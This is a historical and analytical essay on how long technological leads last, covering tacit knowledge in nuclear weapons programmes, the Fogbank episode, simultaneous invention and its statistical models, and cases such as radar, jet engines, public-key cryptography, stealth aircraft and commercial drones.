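By the time Los Alamos opened in 1943, physicists had the basic idea of the bomb and expected the rest to be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told Edward Teller that once there was enough plutonium, it would be obvious how to make a bomb from it. Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff.

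Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of at Hanford. Much of the rest came from practical problems the physicists had underestimated, such as shaping unfamiliar metals and casting explosives without cracks or bubbles. In 18 months, the laboratory used more than 20,000 explosive castings in tests and rejected many more. The physicists also lacked a feel for how materials flow under extreme pressure. They got much of it from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion.

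This history shows that nuclear physics was not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge was tacit. Some of it may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering that the physicists had not learned. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this possibility. They think the historical record is evidence against it, but acknowledge that the historians who compiled the record were not asking this question.

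Their second kind of evidence, which is more direct, comes from interviews they held around 1990 with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American and British weapons laboratories. By then, designers were simulating explosions with programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but they said that even these left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released in a test came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and the designers did not know why.

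Designers therefore also relied on judgment about which results to trust and which small changes would matter. They said a new designer, working under senior colleagues, took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and found that he couldn't.

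The factories depended on this judgment too. For each type of weapon, they sent the designers 150 to 200 reports a month on parts with nicks, scratches or similar defects. Throwing out or fully testing every such part would have cost too much, so the designers had to decide which defects mattered.

The designers had a motive to stress judgment, because a nuclear test ban would have taken away their main way of developing it. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had an interest in defending their programs.

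A bigger problem is that most of the people interviewed had worked on compact, highly efficient weapons, in which a small change can ruin performance. A country's first bomb can be larger and simpler, and its physics tolerates more error. The ten years needed to train an American designer are therefore a poor guide to how long a newcomer needs.

### Programmes that already had the plans

If documents were enough, a country with detailed plans could build a bomb as soon as it had the material. The Soviet Union got such plans in June 1945, when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed it a description and a detailed diagram of the American plutonium bomb. Later that year, the papers reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying the American one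 would be safer.

Khariton had to justify asking for 70 people for the new design centre, but he turned out to need many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The scientists also knew little about manufacturing, so in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as Khariton's deputy to run it. Fuchs's papers did help the team choose a route and, together with the published American history, gave it the confidence to try fewer approaches at once.

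The repeated experiments are ambiguous evidence, because any team would have good reason to check stolen papers, which might contain mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. The Soviet Union was also still producing its plutonium during those years, so the four-year total does not measure how much the missing skill delayed the bomb.

Besides plans, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos as part of the British team. After American cooperation ended in 1946, they helped write a working manual from memory. Fuchs was particularly useful to Britain too, because he remembered the work unusually well and, unlike his colleagues, had taken papers with him.

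The British scientists could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they didn't know how to make all the parts. An early plan gave the whole atomic research establishment fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, with over 1,000 working on weapons. Britain's bomb also differed from the one it was copying. Britain wanted crews to finish assembling the bomb in flight, for safety, and in 1950 the project's leader changed the design because he feared the bomb might become dangerous during assembly.

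Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build the bomb, though it might have been expected to finish faster if tacit knowledge travels with people. This is only weak evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi, because the British programme had less money and struggled to get skilled staff from other parts of government. Twenty people could also bring home only part of what an organisation of 3,000 had learned.

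Pakistan is a better test in one respect, because it may have received material as well as plans. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had tested in 1966, and Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan still reportedly needed several years to master the design, and Dennis concludes that China's help did little to speed up the programme. One American official compared Pakistan's difficulty to having a recipe and still failing to bake the cake at the first attempt. The evidence is thin, since the programme was secret and most of what outsiders know comes from officials and the press.

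### Livermore's failed tests

The United States set up the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California in September 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Its staff could see Los Alamos's diagrams and data and draw on the American stock of fissile material. But few of them had ever designed a nuclear weapon, and bad feeling between the laboratories made it hard for their staff to work together in person.

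Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, were embarrassing failures. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore staff tried to pull the tower down with a Jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos took pictures of it first. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The lab did not have a successful test until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

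Dennis attributes the failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, and both failed bombs used an unusual fissile material. Experienced designers might have avoided that material, or they might have failed with it too. The case shows that access to documents did not make newcomers good at designing something new, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could have copied an existing bomb.

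### What money could buy

Iraq tried to buy as much as possible of what earlier programmes had to make themselves. Its programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, and international inspectors examined it in unusual detail after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi scientists had searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained weapons-related computer programs. Western and Japanese companies had sold Iraq specialised furnaces, presses and measuring equipment. By 1991 the scientists had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but none was a finished, practical weapon. Experts who studied the programme thought its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

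Iraq also struggled to produce fissile material. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that may have been meant to supply plutonium, and Iraq never separated uranium on a large enough scale. Even with excellent designers, it could hardly have tested a bomb by 1991. But the shortage of skilled people held back uranium separation as well as weapon design, so an apparent shortage of material can partly be a shortage of tacit knowledge.

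*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had the parts and plenty of documentation for gas centrifuges, but many of the machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians had been assembling them with bare hands. Centrifuges spin so fast that even traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance them. Discovering this took trial and error, and probably weeks of work, even though it can be written down in one sentence. Much tacit knowledge may be similar, in that people could write it down but nobody has thought to.

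Carrigan also found that successful programmes almost never recruit foreign weapons scientists. They often send their own scientists abroad for training, usually in civilian nuclear science, and bring them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. So a programme that had no contact with foreign bomb designers might still have acquired a good deal of tacit knowledge from foreigners. This supports the idea that skills travel with people, but it also means that governments can acquire those skills without hiring a bomb designer.

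### Evidence that the skill is easier to acquire

The first test in every well-documented foreign programme seems to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against the view that only people trained by earlier designers can design a bomb. It fits better with the weaker view that a new team can acquire the skill but needs time. Foreign programmes had worked for years before their first test, while Livermore had worked for about seven months. Fissile material was also so expensive that the foreign programmes had a strong reason to make sure their first explosion succeeded.

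The hydrogen bomb fits the argument less well. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb did it faster than the United States had. If re-creating tacit knowledge is no easier than creating it, they should have taken about as long.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
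| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter more for building a first atomic bomb than for going on to build a hydrogen bomb. The designers they interviewed were more confident in their calculations for the fusion stage than for the fission stage. The time the United States took to get from one bomb to the other is a poor measure of how hard that step is, because serious doubts about whether early hydrogen bomb designs could work helped to delay it. Later programmes knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and they started with a trained organisation that had already built an atomic bomb.

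The cases make it likely that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a bomb programme, but they give no reliable figure for the delay, mainly because most of the teams did not yet have their fissile material. Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He thinks a programme without it will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments more time to respond. A delay of years seems much better supported than one of decades.

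### Would reinvention be as hard as invention?

The weakest step in the uninvention argument is the claim that re-creating the skill need not be easier than creating it was. MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons why it might be easier in practice. A later generation would know that the bomb is possible, would know which routes had worked, and could get relevant skills from elsewhere. People who run nuclear reactors learn to handle fissile materials and to predict how neutrons behave in them, and some armies and industries have experts on shaping explosions.

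Their third reason is that there may be an easier way to make a crude weapon. Every well-documented foreign programme treated its first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal, and a group that wanted only a crude weapon might need less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that such a group could build one with ordinary equipment and published knowledge if it had fissile material. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which stressed how many kinds of expertise the work would require. No one is known to have tried to settle the question.

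Skills can also be written down over time or built into a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Early on, a laboratory often needed one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Computers have also taken over calculations that teams of women at Los Alamos did on mechanical calculators. Iraq's experience suggests that buying equipment does not remove the need for skill, but some of what a bomb designer had to learn in 1943 is now available in a shop or a textbook.

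These points count strongly against the idea that a later generation would have to start again from where the world was in 1943, but they leave room for a more modest version of the argument. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that a disarmed world could reinvent nuclear weapons, but that it would be much harder than people commonly think. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction. If countries had to spend years recovering the skill, and especially if they also had to produce new fissile material, others would have a better chance of noticing in time. On this view, uninventing the bomb means lengthening the time a country would need to build one again.

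### Fogbank

No country has tried to build a bomb after going two generations without any. But the United States had to relearn how to make one ingredient, a secret material code-named Fogbank. It is used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s. By the time the government needed more, almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

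The NNSA knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would leave two years for relearning the process. In the meantime it would practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the new plant started about a year late, and the NNSA stopped funding the pilot plant for a time. It also dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

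In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for developing a substitute after all, and $24 million for keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay.

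In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe, though it admitted that losing experienced staff had made the work harder. It said it had solved all the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center took GAO's findings as evidence of bad management rather than a lack of expertise.

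GAO blamed management for much of the trouble, and noted that the plant's late start matched the programme's delay almost exactly. This is compatible with lost knowledge also being a cause. Good management would have left more time for relearning, but the NNSA needed that time because it had lost the knowledge. Relearning also took longer than the year's delay suggests, since work in the pilot plant began in 2000 and successful production began only in spring 2008.

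The Fogbank problem seems to have had a small technical cause. *Curating the Stockpile*, a comment by the watchdog group NukeWatch on Los Alamos's account of the recovery, attributes the problem to an impurity. Better records would have prevented the problem only if the original workers had known that the impurity mattered. If they did not know, Fogbank is another case of causal ambiguity.

Fogbank is evidence that a state can lose important know-how in less than twenty years and then recover it. Conditions for recovery were favourable, however, because the NNSA still had working weapons laboratories, a pilot plant and plenty of money, and it had to relearn only one material rather than a whole weapon. A country that had gone two generations without any nuclear weapons would have far more to relearn and fewer people to ask.

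### Losing skill while keeping the weapons

Even a country that keeps its nuclear weapons may lose some of the skill needed to judge them. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust their calculations more during this time, especially as some senior colleagues left. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons.

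The United States stopped testing again in the 1990s, so its designers must now judge old and refurbished weapons without exploding any. The Navy preferred Fogbank to a substitute partly because warheads containing Fogbank had already worked in nuclear tests. Loss of skill remains a practical concern for the laboratories, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has published a magazine issue about how it preserves weapons knowledge and teaches it to new staff.

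### Making disarmament hard to reverse

Recent research on disarmament treats tacit knowledge as one of several things a state would have to give up. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that a nuclear arsenal depends on a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. The system needs constant money and effort, and becomes harder to rebuild as its parts decay. Making disarmament last therefore means "unmaking" the whole system, not just dismantling the warheads.

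Ritchie builds on a 2011 study that ranked forms of disarmament by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. The scale runs from taking warheads apart but keeping the components to giving up all weapons and the means of producing them. Ritchie would extend it to include limits on civilian nuclear power, since a country with reactors and fuel plants is better placed to rearm. He does not say that disarmament must go this far, and such limits would conflict with the right to peaceful nuclear energy in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

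Ritchie also accepts that no process can guarantee that a state will never rearm, because a state determined to do so, whatever the time, difficulty and cost, would probably succeed. He therefore separates a state's capacity to rearm from its intention to do so. Losing tacit knowledge reduces the capacity, but the intention depends on whether the government still thinks the weapons are worth having. His account is speculative because no established nuclear power has disarmed. The closest case is South Africa, which dismantled a small arsenal in the early 1990s.

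## Do shared science and simultaneous invention shorten leads?

A rival's scientists may invent the same thing as the leader's scientists without knowing about the leader's work, if both groups read the same journals and use the same instruments. Keeping that work secret then does little to lengthen the lead.

Sociologists call a discovery made independently by two or more people a "multiple", and one made by only one person a "singleton". *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, a law article (Lemley, 2011; final version 2012), gives several reasons why multiples should be common. New demand sets many people to work on the same problem at once. A sudden change in supply, such as much cheaper batteries, can make an old idea practical for everyone. Inventors also mostly advance in small steps from the same public knowledge, and the laws of physics limit which solutions will work. Robert Noyce and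 Jack Kilby invented the integrated circuit, which puts an electrical circuit on one piece of silicon, within a few months of each other. Noyce was sure that someone else would soon have invented it if his company had not.

### Counting multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of simultaneous discovery or invention, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. By 1961 Robert Merton had collected 264. He argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a university blog post), so the discoveries that need explaining are those made only once. Some of these may have been made only once because other researchers working on the same problem stopped when they read the published answer.

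Merton (1963) added in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has identified well. Historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested whether chance could explain the lists. If many attempts each have a small chance of success, the number of independent successes per discovery should follow a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* successes is then

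P(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!

where *μ* is the average number of successes. If *μ* is 1, about 37 per cent of possible discoveries are never made, 37 per cent are made once and 26 per cent are made more than once. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with a great many discoveries that everyone missed.

Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his own papers, that this distribution predicts almost all the variation in the two earlier lists. He concluded in 1978 that discoveries are not probable enough to be inevitable. A year later he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and found the most support for chance as an explanation, followed by the intellectual climate of the time. His collection eventually reached 1,434 multiples.

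*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found that the Poisson distribution fits badly because a few discoveries in Merton's data, Simonton's data and two newer datasets had far more discoverers than it predicts. One likely reason is that some problems attract many more teams than others. Li and colleagues still think the results support Merton's claim of inevitability. But one of their examples of independent discovery is the double helix of DNA, which they credit both to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling, even though Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

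Lemley reviews about fifteen famous inventions case by case, from the steam engine to the laser. He concludes that such inventions generally came from several people working independently, from many people's small improvements, or from both.

### Problems with the lists

That conclusion combines quite different histories. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016), a post on a patent blog, argues that Lemley wrongly assumes "simultaneous" inventors had the same invention. Edison's light bulb, for example, used a bamboo filament that worked better than the carbonised paper in an earlier bulb by Sawyer and Man. Replying to other critics in *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley described his subject as inventors who both build on one another's work and race against each other. That reasonably describes how technology develops, but it is a weaker claim than saying that each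 inventor would have succeeded alone.

The lists also include inventions made years apart, which matters more for measuring a lead. At least eight people developed steamboats, some of them decades before Robert Fulton patented his. Walter Hunt made a sewing machine ten years before Elias Howe did. Merton's multiples include discoveries that someone repeated years later without knowing of the original. A ten-year lead could decide a war, but inventions made ten years apart would still count as a multiple.

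Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out discoveries made only once, so they cannot show how common simultaneous discovery is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks for studies that count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in one database, more than one team independently worked out the structure of 2.9 per cent of the proteins.

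Important inventions seem to be different. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, checked the history of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had at least described a workable version, and for 72, more than one had succeeded or come close. Potter had to make many judgment calls about which efforts were independent, but only very large errors could bring 72 out of 190 down to 3 per cent.

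The most likely explanation is that important problems attract more people. In the protein database, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Governments usually know that a bomb or a way to detect bombers would be important, so Potter's figure is probably a better guide to strategic technology than the figure for the average scientific paper. But his list includes only inventions that turned out to matter, and rivals may overlook one whose importance is not yet obvious.

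Potter's categories also show how far an idea can be from a working product. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on a kind of transistor in 1926, but he probably never built one because the materials of the time were not good enough. Bell Labs did not file its own patent until 1948. Several groups tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded.

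### How far apart should two teams finish?

A simple model shows how the number of teams affects the lead. Suppose that *n* teams work on the same problem, and that each succeeds at a constant rate *r* per year. The first success takes 1/(*nr*) years on average. There are then *n* − 1 teams left, so the expected gap before the second success is

1/((*n* − 1)*r*)

years. If each team would need ten years on average, *r* is 0.1. With two teams, the first succeeds after an average of five years and the second ten years later. With five teams, the first succeeds after two years and the second two and a half years later. These are averages, and half the gaps between two teams would be shorter than seven years.

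A constant rate means a team is no closer to success after nine years than on its first day. This may be roughly true of waiting for a clever idea, but not of building a factory. Suppose instead that the job takes each of two teams about ten years, with a standard deviation of two years. If they start together, they finish a little over two years apart on average. If one starts five years later, the average gap is about five years.

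Shared science can shorten a lead by making teams start at the same time, as news of nuclear fission did in 1939. A new component that everyone can buy has a similar effect.

Unequal resources lengthen the lead. Suppose, in the constant-rate model, that one team needs five years on average and the other needs twenty. The first success comes after four years on average, the same as with two equal teams that each need eight. But the expected gap between the first and second success is seventeen years instead of eight, because the stronger team usually wins and the weaker one then needs another twenty years on average.

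### Radar and the jet engine

Radar detects an object by sending out radio waves and picking up the echo. Physicists had known since the 1880s that metal reflects radio waves. A German engineer, Christian Hülsmeyer, patented a ship detector in 1904, but it attracted little interest. By the 1930s, governments feared fast bombers, and the radio industry could supply much better electronics. In 1934 and 1935, researchers in Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union all detected ships or aircraft by their echoes, mostly in secret from one another.

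Radar fits the model of teams that start together. No country had the basic invention to itself for long, but Britain used it especially well. By the summer of 1940 it had linked its coastal radar stations by telephone to control rooms that directed fighters. Some German sets were more precise, so Britain's advantage came more from systems integration than from inventing radar first.

The jet engine shows that the size of a lead can depend on the milestone used to measure it. Frank Whittle applied for a British patent in 1930, about five years before Hans von Ohain applied for one in Germany. Both men ran their first engines in 1937. Von Ohain had the backing of the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel, while Whittle struggled for money. A German jet aircraft flew in August 1939, 21 months before a British one. Both countries had jet fighters in service by the summer of 1944.

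Unequal resources turned Whittle's early lead into a German one. The two efforts may not have been fully independent, because Whittle's patent was public before von Ohain filed his own. The German and British fighters of 1944 also had different kinds of engine. The German engine compressed air along its length, while Whittle's design flung the air outward, so the IPBiz objection about unlike inventions applies here too.

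### Public-key cryptography

Older encryption methods require the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps another that decrypts it. Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out this method in secret before academics in the United States did.

| Step | At GCHQ | In public | Gap (years) |
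|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 |
| Encryption based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 |
| A way to agree on a secret key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 |

GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997, so the Americans succeeded without knowing anyone had done it before. They needed no scarce material and little equipment, so conditions for independent invention were nearly ideal. Even so, GCHQ was six years ahead on the general idea.

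Publishing the idea probably made the next step quicker. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had their method within about a year of Diffie and Hellman's paper. GCHQ took more than three years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, but Cocks, a new recruit, reportedly found it within a day of hearing about the problem. The delay seems to have come mainly from how few people knew about the problem. In the model's terms, secrecy kept *n* small. It also limited what GCHQ gained from being first, since the agency seems to have made little practical use of the invention at the time.

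### When rivals stop sharing science

Radar, the jet engine and public-key cryptography are famous examples of simultaneous invention partly because the coincidences are striking. Wars and political divisions provide a different kind of evidence because they cut scientists off from one another. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. The two sides' paper titles also became less alike each year, which suggests that scientists were drifting towards different problems.

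During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When contact became easier around 1990, he found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

Clancy also estimates how long an idea might go undiscovered if its first discoverer dropped it. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will in 20 years. With an annual chance of 10 per cent, which he considers possible for an important idea, that falls to 12 per cent. Shared science therefore seems to shorten leads partly by drawing attention to the same problems. Cutting a rival off from shared science should do less to protect a lead in something the rival already knows it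 wants.

Even so, an increase in independent invention is probably not the main reason competitors now arrive much sooner than they did a century ago. Potter found no clear change between 1800 and 1970 in how often major inventions had several inventors, but Agarwal and Gort found that the time before competitors entered a new market fell steeply over much of that period.

### Knowing that it can be done

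Shared science helps a rival work out how to build something. Someone else's success shows that it can be built, which can be enough to make a government try. If a government thinks a project has a one-in-five chance of success, the result must be worth at least five times the cost to justify the gamble. If someone else's success raises the chance to nine in ten, the result need only be worth slightly more than the cost.

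Rivals can learn something even when scientists stop publishing. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. American and British scientists were withholding papers to keep them from Germany. Flerov guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin that April, urging him to start a programme. The missing papers were evidence that others took the bomb seriously, but not proof that it would work. Soviet spies had also reported on the British project by then, so it is unclear how much Flerov's letter influenced the decision to revive Soviet research.

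The bombing of Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb could work. Six days later, on 12 August 1945, the United States released an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth, known as the Smyth Report. It explained the basic science and described the main ways of producing fissile material, but left out the details of bomb design and much of the engineering. A rival still had to develop these for itself, but it now knew that both uranium and plutonium had worked. In the model, proof that a technology works raises *n* by persuading more teams to start, and information about which routes worked raises *r*.

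Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible may similarly have sped up later programmes. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, other AI developers quickly followed with their own.

How useful an existence proof is depends on the follower's situation. Britain's test in 1952 was better evidence than the American and Soviet tests that France could afford a bomb, because Britain's resources were much closer to France's. An existence proof is less useful to a government that is already convinced, as Britain's was when it decided to pursue a bomb in 1941.

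## Does a technology spread faster when it is sold than when it is a military secret?

A rival that knows a technology works still has to find out how. It can buy and examine a technology that is on sale, but to copy a military secret it has to rely on spies, published science and its own experiments. Selling a technology should therefore shorten the lag before rivals copy it, but sales also give the leader money and practice, which can lengthen the lag again.

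### What a market does for followers and leaders

Anyone who buys a product can take it apart. A supplier that develops a better part for one customer usually wants to sell it to others, so competitors benefit from work the leader may have paid for. Engineers change employers and take their skills with them. Firms publish patents to protect their inventions, and manuals to help customers use and repair their products. Visible profits also attract competitors, which in consumer markets now tend to arrive within a few years.

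Military secrecy blocks most of these channels. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017) reviews the usual reasons for expecting military technology to spread slowly. Classification and export controls limit the flow of information, and the cost of complying with defence contracting rules keeps new firms out.

Sales help the leader because they pay for the next version, as they do for the makers of advanced chips. Volume also brings experience. In American aircraft factories before the Second World War, the labour needed to build each aircraft fell by about 20 per cent every time total output doubled. If a product's cost follows the same rule, the cost of the *n*th unit is

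*c*(*n*) = *c*(1) × *n*^(−0.32)

A newcomer making its ten-thousandth unit then spends more than four times as much per unit as a leader making its millionth. The newcomer can narrow the gap by hiring the leader's staff or buying the same machines.

### The Nene engine

Rolls-Royce first ran the Nene, one of the most powerful jet engines of its time, in October 1944. In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy some, along with a smaller engine, the Derwent, and the right to manufacture both. Britain classed the manufacturing rights as secret and refused to sell them. But it allowed Rolls-Royce to sell 10 Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more the following March, according to Britain's parliamentary record (Hansard, 1948). With 30 Derwents, the total came to 55 engines.

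Britain was deep in debt and wanted Soviet timber. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* reports that Rolls-Royce was confident of staying "several steps ahead" of any buyer. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned that Soviet copies might appear in as little as three to five years.

The Soviets took less than three years to copy the engines. The first engines left Britain in December 1946. Austin Low, a junior minister, told Parliament that by October 1949 Soviet factories were making an almost exact copy in quantity, and the MiG-15 fighter that used it had reached Soviet squadrons (Hansard, 1953). The MiG-15 fought British and American forces in Korea, where it outperformed every American fighter except the F-86. Another minister reported that parts from captured aircraft confirmed the engines were copies of the Nene, some of them modified to give more thrust (Hansard, 1951).

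Low said that Britain had led the Soviet Union in jet engines by about five years in 1946 and by three years or less in 1949, and he blamed the sale for the difference. These were estimates, and Low, a Conservative attacking a decision by the previous Labour government, had a reason to exaggerate the damage. George Wigg, the Labour member who opened the debate, had argued that the Nene was obsolete and that the real secret was the know-how, which nobody could get from the engine itself. The Soviet copies suggest that people could learn more from the engine than Wigg thought.

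Wigg also suggested that without the Nene, the Soviet Union might have developed the German designs it had captured. Low found no evidence that the sale had diverted Soviet engineers from those designs. He pointed out that they already had an airframe for a fast fighter but lacked a good enough engine. The sale therefore sped up the engine work that was holding back the fighter. Britain also sold Nenes to Pakistan, but Pakistan had no aircraft industry that could copy them.

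### Two guarded technologies

Rolls-Royce's next major engine, the Avon, first ran in 1947. It compressed air as the air passed straight through the engine, which was more efficient than the method the Nene shared with Whittle's engine. Britain kept the manufacturing details secret but hoped to export the Comet, an airliner powered by Avons. The United States objected that Communist agents could steal the technology from a foreign airline.

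The British cabinet decided to sell the use of the engine while limiting access to it. No aircraft with an Avon could fly over Communist territory, and for the first 18 months British technicians would do all scheduled maintenance on British soil. Officials considered chaining spare engines to the floor. The argument ended in 1954, when a series of fatal accidents grounded the Comet.

On May Day that year, British and American spies in Moscow filmed a new Soviet bomber. Its engines worked on the same principle as the Avon and appeared to be much more powerful. The Soviet Union had never bought an Avon, but it had captured German engines of this general type at the end of the war, which gave it another way to develop its own.

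The Soviet Union took at most seven years to match the Avon's power, compared with five years from the Nene's first run to the Soviet copy. Guarding the Avon may therefore have gained Britain no more than about two years. The comparison is rough because power is only one measure of an engine, and what Soviet engineers learned from the Nene may have helped them match the Avon sooner.

The United States kept its lead much longer in stealth aircraft, which reflect so little radar energy that they are hard to detect. The first, the F-117, entered service in 1983, and the American government did not admit that it existed until 1988. No other country had one in service until China's J-20 in 2017, 34 years after the F-117.

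Secrecy can explain only part of this lag. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev openly published some of the essential mathematics in 1962, and American engineers used it to design their stealth aircraft, but the Soviet Union did not build one. The Soviet collapse in 1991 then left the United States without its main rival for some years. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) attributes the small number of countries able to copy stealth to its high cost, complexity and lack of civilian uses.

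### Drones from a shop

In January 2013 the Chinese firm DJI released the Phantom, a small camera drone that flew well out of the box. Competitors could buy one and study it. They could also buy motors, batteries and motion sensors from firms that supplied model aircraft and smartphones, and download free flight-control software. The American firm 3D Robotics released a competing drone in 2015, and the camera maker GoPro did the same in 2016.

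3D Robotics stopped making consumer drones in 2016. GoPro recalled its drone within weeks of its release because some lost power in flight, and it stopped selling drones in 2018. DJI kept cutting prices and releasing better models, and continued to dominate the world market. Selling drones openly let rivals enter the market within a few years, but it also gave DJI the revenue and experience to stay ahead.

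Armed groups, meanwhile, could get the technology as soon as they could afford to buy it. By 2016 Islamic State was using small commercial drones in Iraq, and it was soon dropping grenades from them. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used such drones in huge numbers since 2022. Ukraine had only a small drone industry before the war, but in 2024 it made more than a million drones, largely from commercial parts. When a technology is on sale, the time before an opponent can use it can therefore be much shorter than the replication lag.

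### What an armed force must pay and change

The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory tries to explain how quickly a new way of fighting spreads among armed forces, whether they make the equipment or buy it. One factor is financial intensity, mainly the cost of each unit of hardware. The other is organisational capital, an armed force's ability to change its training, its promotions and its idea of its main job. The more an innovation requires of either, the more slowly it should spread. *Emerging Technology + International Security* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, sorts Horowitz's examples as follows.

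| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Fast: chemical warfare | Medium: blitzkrieg, suicide terrorism |
| **High cost** | Medium: nuclear weapons | Slow: carrier warfare |

Aircraft carriers show why organisation matters. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed. According to the Atlantic Council's summary of Horowitz's argument, it was easy in the 1930s to put a flat deck on a cargo ship but hard to work out how to operate aircraft from it.

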